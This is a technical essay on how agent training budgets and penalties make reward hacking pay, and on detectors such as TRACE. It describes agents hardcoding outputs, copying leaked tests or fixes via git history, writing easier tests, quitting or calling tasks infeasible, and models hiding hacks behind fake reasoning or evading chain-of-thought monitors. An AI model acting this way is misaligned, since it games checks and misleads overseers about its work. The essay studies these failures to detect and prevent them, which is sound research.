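*SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects rollouts within a group while training a 27-billion-parameter model on long software tasks. The model makes two complete attempts at each task, and the system then launches four continuations from a saved point in each attempt. For each attempt, it keeps the first three continuations to finish evaluation and cancels the fourth, so that one slow continuation doesn't hold up the training step. It always keeps the two original attempts, so each group has eight rollouts.

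This selection favors hacks only mildly. If hacks are rare and always finish before honest continuations, they become a third more common among the continuations that the system keeps, and a quarter more common in the whole group. But the system also replaces any task for which fewer than three continuations of either attempt finish, so tasks that often run out of time may drop out of training.

*SPROUT*'s scoring of the hardest tasks matters more. When both original attempts fail, a continuation that passes gets an advantage of 1 and one that fails gets 0. *SPROUT* then divides each attempt's loss by the number of tokens the attempt contributes. Failed hacks on these tasks are therefore not penalized, and short successes get more weight per token. This combination gave the hack 33 times as much reinforcement in the running example. The first successful continuation of an attempt contributes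 its whole history, but later ones contribute only the tokens after the part they share with it. A two-command hack among the later ones would concentrate its full advantage on very few tokens.

Liu, Wang and colleagues report that the model solved 84.3% of the tasks on SWE-bench Pro v2 Hard, a software benchmark, compared with 74.5% after ordinary GRPO. The average training step took 2.28 hours instead of 3.77, though much of the speedup probably came from reusing saved work. They don't report how the cancelled continuations differed from the others or how often the model hacked.

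A short hack would also have to pass tests that the model can't see, which hardcoding rarely does. The model is more likely to hack by using leaked test details, because the model that plans the continuations reads the test results. When the researchers passed the planner's advice on as a message, the working model often quoted test names or expected values from it. The planner now writes the first step of each continuation as if it were the working model, and a judge rejects steps that mention hidden tests.

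## Turn, time and context budgets in agent training

Agents have turn, time and context budgets, and running out of any one can end a rollout before the agent submits a solution. These limits are much more likely to stop a 40-call solution than a 2-call hack, just as a response cap is more likely to cut off a long answer. But when an agent hits a limit, its work remains in a repository, where the checker can still test it. The agent also decides how much of its budget to use for checking its own work, and it can easily skip this.

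### How a rollout ends

In most systems, the agent ends its own rollout by calling a submit tool. If it doesn't, the harness stops it at one of three limits. A turn limit caps the number of rounds, each consisting of one model reply and the output of its tool call. A context limit caps the tokens in the history, including every file the agent opens. A timeout caps the running time. Running the tests uses up all three budgets, because it takes a turn, adds a log to the history and takes time, especially when the test suite is slow.

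Developers often set tighter limits for training than for evaluation. Tang, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Training the Whole Agent, Not Just the Model*, trained a 9-billion-parameter model to repair software with at most 60 turns and 64K tokens of context, and evaluated it with 150 turns and 128K. The tighter limits save computing time. Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, began with 40 turns and 65K tokens and later doubled both. Song, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Master*, allowed as many as 150 turns in training, with 108K tokens and 90 minutes.

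Tang and colleagues' agent had a limit of 60 turns, which left it little room to spare. With ordinary GRPO, its training rollouts averaged 52 turns, so at most about a quarter of them can have ended within 30 turns.

A hack can earn more than honest work under the training limit but less under the evaluation limit. Suppose that honest attempts in the running example vary as widely in calls as they did in tokens, with half finishing within 40 calls and 90% within 160, and that each turn contains one call. With the same lognormal curve as before, about 65% of honest attempts finish within 60 turns and 89% within 150. Honest attempts earn 0.39 on average under the 60-turn training limit and 0.53 under the 150-turn evaluation limit. The hack earns 0.50 under both, so training would favour it.

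The real spread is probably narrower. Song and colleagues collected worked examples from two stronger models, and most successful runs took between 20 and 60 turns. A 60-turn limit would cut off relatively few of those runs, but the model in training is usually weaker than those two.

### Charging for every call

Instead of stopping the agent at a limit, a developer can subtract a small charge *c* from the reward for each tool call. In the running example, honest attempts and hacks earn the same when

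$$0.6 - 40c = 0.5 - 2c, \quad \text{so} \quad c = \frac{0.1}{38} \approx 0.0026$$

If the penalty is above the break-even point, the hack earns more reward than the honest solution. At break-even, the penalty takes about a tenth of a point from a 40-call solution, which a developer could easily see as a mild incentive to be efficient. If the penalty applies only to successful rollouts, the break-even value is about 0.0043.

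Discounting has a similar effect. In many areas of reinforcement learning, the final reward is multiplied by a factor γ < 1 for each step before it, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99 per call, the hack earns 0.5 × 0.99² = 0.49 and the honest path earns 0.6 × 0.99⁴⁰ = 0.40. They earn the same when γ is about 0.995. Plain GRPO has no discount.

An unreliable system can favour short attempts, however, much as a discount factor does. If one call in a hundred crashed the run and the crash counted as a failure, a 40-call attempt would survive 67% of the time and a 2-call hack 98% of the time. Song and colleagues exclude rollouts that fail because of container or server errors from both the reward calculation and the update, since they consider such failures unrelated to the agent's behaviour. The agent then no longer gets zero reward for these failures, but if server errors occur at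 random times, the exclusion still removes a larger share of long rollouts than of short ones.

A per-call penalty also affects whether the agent should try at all. An honest attempt is worth making only if its chance of passing exceeds its total penalty. For a 40-call attempt that passes 60% of the time, the penalty must be below 0.015 per call. If the task is harder and the attempt passes only 10% of the time, any penalty above 0.0025 per call makes stopping immediately the better choice.

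Russell and Norvig's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach* has long made the same point with a gridworld of four by three squares. One corner is an exit with a reward of +1, the square directly below it is an exit with a reward of −1, and the agent slips sideways on one move in five. With a penalty of 0.04 per move, the best policy takes a longer route to avoid the −1 exit, but with a penalty above about 1.6 per move, it takes the nearest exit, even if that is the −1 exit.

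From the square below the bad exit, the good exit is four moves away and the bad one is one move away. Without the slips, and with a penalty of *c* per move, the agent scores 1 − 4*c* at the good exit and −1 − *c* at the bad one, so the bad exit is the better choice when *c* is above two thirds. The gridworld's agent knows every consequence of its moves and chooses correctly given the penalty, so the mistake is in how the penalty was set.

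Golubev and colleagues did charge for turns when they trained a 72-billion-parameter model to fix real GitHub issues. They adapted DAPO's soft overlong punishment, counting turns instead of tokens:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \begin{cases} 0 & n < 10 \\ \dfrac{10 - n}{T_{\max} - 10} & n \ge 10 \end{cases}$$

Here *n* is the number of turns and *T*max is the turn limit. Each turn after the tenth reduces the reward by 0.033 when the limit is 40 and by 0.014 when it is 80. In the running example, with no penalty for the first ten turns, the hack earns more on average than the honest solution once the penalty exceeds 0.0033 per turn. The two penalties are about ten and four times that threshold. With the 40-turn limit, a correct 40-turn solution scores 0, the same as a 2-turn hack that fails. With the 80-turn limit it scores 0.57, and honest attempts would have to pass 93% of the time to match the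 hack's average reward.

Golubev and colleagues penalized each turn, but their agent did not start rushing. Its score on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 GitHub issues, rose from 20.5% to 35.7% in the first stage of reinforcement learning and to 39.0% in the second. In the second stage, its average rollout became much longer, and more rollouts ended with a submission. The hidden tests probably explain much of why it didn't rush, because a two-turn rollout has almost no chance of passing them. The second stage also doubled the turn limit, more than halved the penalty per turn and dropped the easier tasks, so it is impossible to tell which change made the rollouts longer. The penalty would be more dangerous in an environment with an easy hack, but Golubev and colleagues report success and length and don't count hacks.

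### Agents that solve the issue and never submit

Song and colleagues first trained a 32-billion-parameter model on about 60,000 worked examples of software repair, then applied reinforcement learning with hidden tests. Early in reinforcement learning, about 20% of rollouts ran out of turns, tokens or time. In these rollouts, the agent kept writing and revising its own unit tests without submitting, and it received a reward of 0.

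Song and colleagues ran the hidden tests on the code left by the truncated rollouts and found that 24.3% of those rollouts had already resolved the issue. They blame underconfidence, which led the agent to run redundant checks, and the agent's own tests, which were stricter than the task required.

About 5% of all rollouts were therefore correct but received no reward. The average reward started at about 0.35. If both figures describe the same stage of training, about one correct patch in eight went unrewarded because of the limits. In the running example, the hack overtakes honest work when a limit cuts off one correct solution in six, so even these generous budgets come close to that threshold.

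The average reward then fell until training collapsed. Song and colleagues had given truncated rollouts a reward of 0 and left them out of the loss, following the recipe for DeepSWE, an earlier open-source agent. DeepSWE's developers recommended this because it made training more stable. Song and colleagues suggest that the recipe worked there because DeepSWE was trained from scratch on simpler tasks, whereas their own model had already learned to work through long, varied ones.

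Golubev and colleagues suggest that leaving out truncated rollouts can backfire because, in their experience, many overlong rollouts come from an agent stuck in a repetitive loop. If training discards them, the agent receives no penalty for looping and may loop more often. Work by He and colleagues found a similar effect with single responses. But penalizing every truncated rollout would also have punished the 24.3% of Song and colleagues' truncated rollouts that had succeeded.

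Song and colleagues fixed this by having the harness submit the agent's work for it. When a rollout hits a limit, the harness runs the tests on the current state of the repository. A passing patch gets a reward of 1 if the agent submitted it and 0.5 if the limit ended the rollout. A failing patch gets 0 either way. With this reward, training was stable, the average reward rose, and the agent gradually used more turns. Its score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 57.8% before reinforcement learning to 61.4% after it.

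In the running example, the repair makes a small but decisive difference. The table assumes that 80% of honest attempts submit in time, that 60% of those pass, and that 24.3% of those that don't submit in time leave behind code that passes.

| Reward for a truncated rollout | Average for honest attempts | Average for hacks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.480 | 0.500 |
| 0.5 if the code passes | 0.504 | 0.500 |
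| 1 if the code passes | 0.529 | 0.500 |

Full credit would favour honest work more, but it would also remove the incentive to submit on time. Forced submission also rewards late hacks. If an agent gives up after a long search, hardcodes an output just before the limit and fails to submit, it can now get half a point instead of nothing.

Song and colleagues also recorded agents trying a short hack in place of honest work. The agents tried the commands `git log` and `git show` to retrieve the official fix for an issue. During training, the environment blocked both commands and answered any attempt with a warning. When the researchers lifted the block at evaluation, the trained agent's score fell from 61.4% to 58.4%. They identified this hack in 28 runs, of which 16 (57%) passed. They think the agent used the hack poorly because it had never practised it. The agent chose which tasks to hack,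 so the 57% isn't a fair estimate of the hack's pass rate on all tasks. Still, this case shows that a hack can be shorter than an honest solution without being more successful, as the running example assumes.

Golubev and colleagues note that a binary reward encourages an agent to submit a patch "at any cost", even when the patch is unlikely to be right. A wrong patch and no patch both earn 0, so submitting something can only help. Song and colleagues' agent, which never submitted, had the same incentive but hadn't yet learned to act on it.

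This incentive extends to hacks when an agent is about to run out of turns without a solution. A hollow implementation or a hardcoded value takes one or two calls, and the agent loses no reward if it fails, unless admitting failure would have earned more than a wrong patch. An agent that knows how many turns it has left can also save such an attempt for the end. Song and colleagues show the agent how many turns remain after each one, to help it plan and finish earlier.

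### Rewards tied to a stated budget

Lamb, Golinski and colleagues (2026), in *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints*, studied how to train an agent to stay within a budget that changes from task to task. They trained models of 4 and 9 billion parameters mainly on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent carries out requests by writing Python over many turns. Each rollout had a random budget of steps, tool calls or tokens, and the agent saw the total and remaining amount at every turn. The final reward was not discounted, so any pressure to finish early came from the budget and its penalties.

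They compared eleven ways of computing the reward. Six are applied below to the running example with two budgets, one that just covers the honest path and one that covers half of it. *C* is the amount used divided by the budget.

| Rule | Budget 40 calls: hack | Budget 40 calls: honest | Budget 20 calls: hack | Budget 20 calls: honest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over budget earns 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0 |
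| Over budget earns −1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Linear deduction beyond the budget, up to 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| S-shaped deduction beyond the budget, up to 1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.16 |
| Deduct *C*/2 from the first step, up to 1 | 0.48 | 0.10 | 0.45 | −0.40 |
| S-shaped deduction from the first step, up to 1 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.36 | −0.28 |

When the budget covers the honest solution, honest work scores higher than the hack under the rules that deduct nothing within the budget, but the hack scores far higher under the two rules that deduct from the first step. When the budget covers only half of the work, the hack scores higher under all six rules, and under four of them an honest 40-call attempt scores lower than giving up immediately.

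The second rule ranks a failure within the budget above a success that exceeds it, so an agent that expects to overspend should stop. In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, this rule generally produced the best compliance with the budget. But its success rate within the budget, averaged over budgets and experiments, was 6.0 percentage points below the best method's, compared with 3.3 points for the rule that gives overspending a reward of 0. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the harsher penalty may make the agent hesitant near the limit.

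Stopping rollouts at the budget during training did worse than either, scoring 7.6 points below the best method. The rule that gives overspending a 0 lets the rollout continue past the budget, so the extra tokens receive a negative advantage whenever another rollout in the group succeeds. With a hard stop, those tokens are never part of training. Letting rollouts continue takes more computing time, however.

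Some of the efficiency the agents learned was honest. With a budget of 10 steps, agents trained with the better budget rewards made about 1.9 tool calls per step, while an agent trained on task success alone made about one. The prompt advised all of them to combine calls, so the reward seems to have taught them to follow the advice. In the running example, putting two calls in each turn would cut the honest path from 40 turns to 20 and roughly double the largest per-turn penalty at which it is still worthwhile. Combining calls would shorten the hack much less, because it has few left to combine.

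Lamb and colleagues measured success and compliance, but the table's figures for hacks are predictions from their reward formulas. Most of their comparisons use a single training run per method.

### Saving effort without breaking a test

An agent that is trying, in some sense, to do the task can also save effort by stopping early, writing an easy test for its own code, or submitting without testing. This isn't reward hacking as defined here, because the agent doesn't get around the checker. But the same budgets encourage it, because verification makes an attempt longer and only slightly raises the chance of passing.

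Suppose that 10 of the 40 calls in the honest path go into testing and review, and that they raise the pass rate from 57% to 60%. These calls increase the agent's average reward unless each call carries a penalty of more than 0.003. A turn limit can also make it better to skip them, even without a penalty. If the spread of lengths stays the same, 74% of the shorter attempts finish within 60 turns, compared with 65% of the longer ones. An agent that skips testing and review then earns 0.42 on average, compared with 0.39 for one that does both.

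Tang and colleagues found that their agents ran tests less often as training went on. With ordinary GRPO, test runs fell 45%, from 2.87 per rollout at the start of the first pass through the training tasks to 1.58 at the start of the second. They fell 44% in a configuration where a stronger model supplied written guidance on repair strategies, and 57% in one where the agent had a testing tool and reminders to use it.

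The researchers caution that each figure comes from one training run and that they have not established the cause. Possible causes include the 60-turn limit and the agent's earlier experience with the same tasks, which might have let it solve them with fewer tests. The agent may also have learned that many of its tests didn't change the outcome.

Tang and colleagues responded by changing the tool that prepares the patch so that it automatically runs the related tests and reports any failures before submission. The agent no longer had to decide to run tests or spend a separate turn on them. With the same model and tasks, the pass rate rose by 6.3% relative to the previous harness. This suggests that the skipped tests had some value, although the researchers did not check whether the gain was statistically significant.

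In another experiment, they gave the agent hints during training that named the file and function to change and stated the edit. Its rollouts used 41% fewer tokens, and it passed more often. When evaluated without hints, it averaged 32.7% over three benchmarks, compared with 35.3% for an agent trained without them. The hints had let it skip finding the relevant code and deciding how to change it, which it still had to do in evaluation. An agent rewarded for a hack in training would presumably miss the same practice.

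By contrast, Song and colleagues' agent used more turns after reinforcement learning than before, with a peak between 120 and 140, and ran more commands and edits. The researchers interpret this as more repeated testing and debugging. Their training allowed 150 turns, 2.5 times as many as Tang and colleagues' did. We would expect this difference if tight limits reduce verification, but the two projects also used different models, tasks and rewards.

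Under the original reward, the agent that tested its own code too strictly earned nothing for its strictness. An agent with an easier test would have submitted the same code and passed. Training on outcome rewards under a limit therefore gives agents a reason to write easier tests, whether or not those tests catch real errors.

### Early stopping in finished models

Deployed models behave similarly. *SWE-Marathon* gave 13 combinations of agents and models 20 tasks, such as writing a C compiler or porting Kubernetes (a system for running software across many machines) to Rust. Each task would take human experts an estimated 40 to 400 hours, and the agents had 2 to 10 hours. An average attempt used 27.2 million tokens. Every combination solved fewer than 30% of the tasks. When they failed, the agents had often checked their own work poorly, declared the task infeasible or stopped too early.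 In 13.8% of the 1,300 rollouts, the agent tried to exploit the environment or the verifier.

*SWE-Marathon* can't show whether training under budgets causes agents to stop early or exploit the verifier, because it tests finished models whose training it did not control. Both behaviors save effort, but an agent may also stop because it wrongly believes that it has finished, particularly when the visible tests cover less than the hidden ones.

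Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) uses the term agentic "laziness" for a model that stops work too soon, gives incomplete answers or cuts corners. Anthropic trained the model with precise information about how much of its context window it had used, so that it would learn to wrap up near the limit and keep working when the limit was far away. Anthropic reports that this, together with other measures, was effective against the problem, but doesn't report the effect of the context information separately.

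In Lamb and colleagues' experiments, only agents whose reward depended on the budget consistently adjusted their usage to it. The untrained models and the agent trained only on task success saw the same budget messages but often exceeded their budgets. The agent trained on task success also used about the same amount whatever its budget.

### Varying the budget alone

Song and colleagues provide the cleanest evidence of how budgets affect success. They fixed their trained agent's context at 128K tokens and varied its turn limit from 25 to 150. The share of issues it solved rose with the limit and levelled off after about 125 turns. Because nothing else changed, the limit caused the difference. The model was no longer learning during this evaluation, so the result shows that an agent solves fewer issues under a tight limit, but not what it would learn if trained under one.

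Lamb and colleagues come closer because they draw the budget for each training rollout at random, independently of the task. Differences in resource use between tight and generous budgets are therefore caused by the budget. Neither they nor Song and colleagues, who tested turn limits, looked for hacks, so the claim that a tighter agent budget makes hacking more frequent still rests on the arithmetic above.

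The studies that do count hacks vary other factors. The Reward Hacking Benchmark links tool-use tasks into chains and found more exploits at a chain length of five. A longer chain makes the honest path longer, which fits the effort-gap explanation, but it also gives the agent more places to find a shortcut and more chances to go wrong. *SWE-Marathon* sets time limits by expected task difficulty, so any link between the limit and hacking would be confounded with difficulty.

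A larger budget could even increase reward hacking. *SWE-Marathon* argues that long tasks give agents the time and access to probe for weaknesses in a checker. An agent with 150 turns can finish more honest solutions than one with 60, but it can also search longer for an exploit, such as the leaked fix in Gui's experiment. A larger budget should therefore discourage hacks that work immediately but leave more room for hacks that take time to find.

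Lamb and colleagues' design could separate these effects with little modification. Researchers could add a known loophole to the tasks, count hacks at each randomly assigned budget, and record the turn at which each hack began. Based on the running example, immediate hacks should become more common as the budget shrinks below the length of an honest solution. Hacks that begin after a long search should become rarer, because the agent would run out of turns before finding the loophole.

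## Detecting hacks by how little reasoning they need

Researchers would have to recognise hacks before they could count them at each budget. A program can detect a hack that overwrites a test by finding the edit. But a model that copies a leaked answer can hide the copying behind a page of plausible algebra, and a second language model reading the page may find nothing wrong. The effort gap offers another way to catch such a hack. If the answer never depended on the algebra, the model should be able to give it without the algebra.

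In October 2025, Wang and colleagues built a detector on this idea called TRACE (Truncated Reasoning AUC Evaluation). It measures how much of its own chain of thought a model needs to earn the outcome reward.

### Cutting the chain of thought

TRACE takes one finished response and works in four steps:

1. Cut the chain of thought at several fractions of its length.
2. After each cut, insert the markers that end the reasoning and open the answer, so that the model has to answer at once.
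3. Sample several answers and run the training checker on each. The average is the expected reward at that cut.
4. Plot the expected reward against the fraction kept and take the area under the curve. This area is the TRACE score.

For math problems, Wang and colleagues sample five answers at each point where they cut off the reasoning. For coding problems, they take only the most probable answer and score it by the share of tests it passes, or give it a score of 1 if it triggers a fault in the checker.

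The table shows made-up results for two responses to the same mathematics problem. Both contain 4,000 tokens of reasoning and end in the correct answer, but one model copied the answer from a leak in the prompt.

| Share of reasoning kept | Hack: forced answers that pass | Honest solution: forced answers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 25% | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| 50% | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
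| 75% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| 100% | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

Averaging each pair of neighbouring points and weighting each interval by a quarter gives the hack an area of (0.9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 0.975 and the honest solution an area of (0 + 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.7)/4 = 0.275.

The honest curve has a realistic shape, at least for small models on simple mathematics. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) stopped two Qwen2.5 models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, after their first reasoning step on grade-school math problems. At that point, they had the right answer to fewer than 5% of the problems they eventually got right.

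TRACE uses the same checker as training, faults included, so it doesn't need a true reward. It tests whether a forced answer passes the checker, whereas earlier work on truncated reasoning tested whether the answer matched the model's final one. Matching can miss a hack, because when a faulty checker accepts any negative number, a hacking model may give a different negative number at every cut and still earn the reward each time.

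### Tests on planted loopholes

Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, in environments with loopholes that they had planted themselves.

| | Leaked answer | Faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | The correct answer stands before the question, like a problem number | Accepts any negative number |
| Code | The prompt contains a correct program, tells the model not to use it, and asks it to admit cheating if it does | Accepts any program containing the word "else" |

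They trained each model until it earned more reward than a counterpart trained on the same tasks without the loophole. They labeled individual responses using counterfactual tests. When the answer had been leaked, they replaced it with a wrong answer and counted the original response as a hack if the model then failed. When the checker was faulty, they graded the response again with a correct checker.

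A developer usually has no honest counterpart for comparison, so TRACE bases its threshold on the initial policy, the model before reinforcement learning. That model gets rewards mostly on the easiest problems, which need the least reasoning. If a trained model passes harder problems with even less reasoning, TRACE classifies it as hacking. With a threshold of 0.35, for example, TRACE would flag the hack in the table but not the honest solution.

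The competing detector was a chain-of-thought monitor, a larger language model that reads the response and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluation. Wang and colleagues compared the two by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged responses that are hacks) with recall *R* (the share of hacks that the detector flags):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

A detector that catches 60 of 100 hacks and also flags 20 honest responses has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.6 and an F1 of 0.67.

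In the first test, the hacks came from hacking models and the honest responses from their twins. TRACE improved on a 72-billion-parameter monitor by over 65% in mathematics and on a 32-billion-parameter one by over 30% in code. The monitor did worst on the negative-number loophole. The model left its derivation intact and put a minus sign in front of the final answer, so the text contained almost nothing for the monitor to flag, but when forced to answer early, the model already gave negative numbers. Increasing the monitor's size from 14 billion to 72 billion parameters helped only a little, and larger hacking models were harder for every monitor to catch because they wrote better justifications.

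A detector might do well on that test by telling two models apart. The harder test used responses from a single 3-billion-parameter model that had learned to use leaked answers, on problems with and without a leak. In mathematics, TRACE reached an F1 near 1.0, compared with about 0.7 for the monitor. In code, TRACE scored about 0.6 and the monitor less than 0.1.

The code result is less impressive than the comparison with the monitor suggests. If 43% of the responses were hacks, a detector that flagged everything would also have an F1 of 0.6. TRACE clearly did better than the monitor, which detected very little there, but an F1 of 0.6 is too low for a developer to rely on when deciding which responses to throw away.

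*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026), co-written by the first author of TRACE, also reports less favourable results for TRACE in mathematics. It used the same leaked problem numbers but concentrated on checkpoints from early in training, when hacks were present but not yet dominant. TRACE reached at most 53% F1 in those steps, and the monitor 43%. In code, TRACE again scored around 60%. The original mathematics test began only once the hacking model was earning more than its twin, which probably explains most of the difference. By step 20 of the later runs, 92% of responses were hacks, and a developer with a clean test set would have noticed without any detector. TRACE is therefore weakest early in training, when a warning would be most useful.

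Real training data may contain a loophole in only one of its sources. When Wang and colleagues leaked answers in about 25% of the problems, or applied the faulty checker to 50% of them, TRACE's F1 score still rose above 0.8 once the model began to hack. They then sorted the responses into two clusters by TRACE score alone and asked a language model what distinguished them. It identified the leaked problem number, which it could not do from clusters based on the monitor's labels. It had some help, though, because the prompt told it that hacking cases typically have hints at the beginning of the question.

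### Why visible length fails

The hacking model's TRACE score rose sharply, but its reasoning stayed about as long as that of its honest counterpart, so looking for short responses would have missed the drop in effort.

One example shows why a hacked response can be long. In the problem, a chess knight earns carrots for landing on black squares and pays rent for each move, and the leaked answer is 0. The model worked through the squares, calculated a net gain of 2 carrots, asked whether such a path was possible, decided it was, and then concluded that the maximum was 0. Most of the response reads like an honest attempt and is about as long as one, but the final answer contradicts the reasoning. In other examples, the model reached the wrong number, "noticed" an error and changed its answer to the leaked one.

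The prompt included an instruction to show work, the checker did not grade that work, and the reward had no length penalty. The model therefore kept both the hack and the written justification, even though the hack made the justification unnecessary.

Wang, Pham and colleagues compared the average word counts of hacks and honest responses at two checkpoints on mathematics and two on logic questions from a law-school admission test. The averages never differed by more than about 4%. At one mathematics checkpoint, hacks averaged 299 words and honest responses 288, but at the next, honest responses were longer.

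The 1.5-billion-parameter model, by contrast, learned to write "else" without any chain of thought. Wang and colleagues had to leave it out of the comparison because TRACE and the monitor both need reasoning to analyze. A token count would have detected this hack immediately, but it works only when the model has dropped its reasoning, so it makes sense to use it alongside TRACE. TRACE would probably become less useful under a length penalty, which encourages models to leave out unneeded reasoning.

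Long responses are also a poor sign of honest effort because they can be less accurate. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) compared response length with accuracy for eight model variants on four sets of hard mathematics and science questions, and found an average correlation of −0.594.

### Early answers without a hack

TRACE assumes that an honest model can't answer correctly until it has done most of the reasoning. This assumption fails whenever the model can guess the answer or recall it in one step. With four options, a model that guesses whenever it hasn't worked out the answer passes a quarter of the time before it has done any reasoning. In the worked example, this would raise the honest solution's score from 0.275 to about 0.46 and hardly change the hack's. Wang and colleagues saw models rely less on their reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions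 and on logic puzzles with few possible answers. Guessing may itself be a hack in such tasks, but then honest and hacking responses both produce early answers.

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found the same thing in large reasoning models with no planted loophole. They forced the models to answer early and also trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to predict the final answer. In 215 of DeepSeek-R1's 522 responses on MMLU, a broad test that mostly requires recall, the probe was at least 90% confident in the final answer throughout the reasoning. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the answer emerged gradually, as TRACE predicts. On MMLU, the probes could predict the answer earlier in larger models.

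A model that honestly gets better at a task may become able to answer more questions early in its reasoning, and so exceed the threshold set by its initial policy's score without any hack. In the one case that Wang and colleagues report for GRPO, the honest model's score instead fell during training. However, that was a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, and larger models on easier tasks may behave differently.

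Overthinking raises the score too. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) report that reasoning models often settle on an answer in a single step, well before they stop writing, and that the remaining steps don't change the answer's probability. Stopping at that point shortened chains of thought by up to 55% with a negligible effect on performance. If the honest solution in the table continued for another 4,900 tokens after reaching its answer, 55% of it would be unnecessary. The forced answers would then pass 0, 1, 5, 5 and 5 times out of 5, and the score would rise from 0.275 to 0.675, well above the threshold, even though the solution was honest. Wang and colleagues suggest measuring this inflation on clean questions and adjusting the threshold, but they did not test this.

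The threshold can also be too high from the start. If the initial policy already uses leaked answers on half of the problems, and its honest responses average 0.3, its overall average, and so the threshold, is about 0.64. A hack that needs the first third of the reasoning would then go undetected. Wang and colleagues propose computing the threshold from a small set of problems believed to be free of loopholes, or using a percentile instead of the average.

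Their loopholes were also simpler than real ones, as they acknowledge. In the code setting with the faulty checker, the model often wrote nonsensical programs, which made the hacks easier for the monitor to detect. A model is more likely to write out a hack that takes some reasoning. When it had to calculate the leaked answer from an expression, it wrote down the calculation, and the monitor could catch the hack.

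TRACE has so far been applied only to single responses. Using it on an agent would mean stopping the agent after some of its tool calls and running the checker on the repository as it stands, which takes far more computing time than forcing an answer. The test could also make honest agents look suspicious. Song and colleagues' software agent sometimes kept testing after it had resolved the issue, so its code would have passed even if the agent had been stopped early. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict from a model's activations, before it had written any reasoning, whether it would call a tool, so an early decision doesn't prove that the model took a shortcut.

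Reading an agent's written reasoning instead isn't a safe alternative. The judge on *Terminal Wrench* missed far more hacks without that reasoning. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026) trained a small model on the same collection, and it lost most of its ability to detect hacks when they removed the reasoning.

### Other ways to measure hidden effort

*Self-Commitment Latency* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own final answer in place of the reward, so a developer can test a deployed model on questions that have no checker. The method cuts off the chain of thought every 30 tokens, makes the model answer five times from each cut, and counts how many answers match the final one. The latency is the fraction of the reasoning completed when at least four of the five first match.

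They ran a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 50 grade-school problems, once normally and once with the correct answer added as a hint. The median latency was 0.727 without the hint and 0.032 with it. Their main measure of separation is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen honest response scores as more honest than a randomly chosen hinted one, where 0.5 is chance. It was 0.878 overall and 0.931 on the 40 problems the model solved both with and without the hint.

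This small study tested a model that had not learned to hack. The hint was explicit and stayed in the prompt during every forced answer, so an early match is roughly what one would expect. The method would also miss the negative-number hack if the model gave a different negative number each time, because the numbers wouldn't match the final one even though they all earned the reward. It also takes a lot of compute, needing more than 650 forced answers for a 4,000-token chain of thought, compared with 25 in the worked example for TRACE.

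Chen and colleagues avoid forced answers altogether with what they call the deep-thinking ratio. A language model processes each token through a stack of layers, and one can convert the state after any layer into a provisional prediction of the next token. For each token, they find the first layer *c* at which this prediction comes close to the final one, with a distance (the Jensen–Shannon divergence) of at most 0.5. A token counts as deep-thinking if that happens only in roughly the last 15% of the layers. For a response of *T* tokens from a model with *L* layers, the ratio is

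$$\text{DTR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf{1}\left[c_t \ge \lceil 0.85\,L \rceil\right]$$

In a model with 36 layers, a token counts only if it remains unsettled until layer 31. Function words and stock phrases often settle early, while the results of calculations settle late. Chen and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.687 between the share of tokens that count and accuracy, compared with −0.594 between length and accuracy. However, the correlation for the share was −0.657 for one model on the 2024 AIME, and all of the correlations come from sorting responses into only five bins.

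These results concern accuracy, and Wang and colleagues mention that others might try the ratio on hacks. There is some reason to expect this to work. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the answer "13" settled in earlier layers once it had appeared in the text, so a model that copies a number from its prompt might also settle on it early. But a fluent justification of a wrong derivation still contains calculations, and a model might compute these just as deeply even if it is going to ignore them.

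Wang, Pham and colleagues reran TRACE to compare it with gradient fingerprints, a method that detects hacks without measuring effort. It computes how training on a response would change selected layers of the model, compresses that change into a short vector, and sorts the vectors into two clusters. A strong language model then inspects 16 responses from each cluster to decide which one contains the hacks. The method reached about 80% F1 in code and 67 to 77% in the early steps of mathematics, better than TRACE in both. Its F1 fell to 16% when 92% of the mathematics responses were hacks, because the clustering favours groups of similar size.

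### Training against the detector

If a high TRACE score indicates a hack, a developer could subtract it from the reward. Wang and colleagues expect this to backfire. Other researchers had found that models trained against a chain-of-thought monitor learned to hide their hacks from it, and the equivalent here would be a hack whose forced answers pass only when the chain of thought is complete. In the worked example, such a hack would score 0.125, less than half the honest solution's score, so the penalty would reduce its reward by less. Wang and colleagues left the experiment to others.

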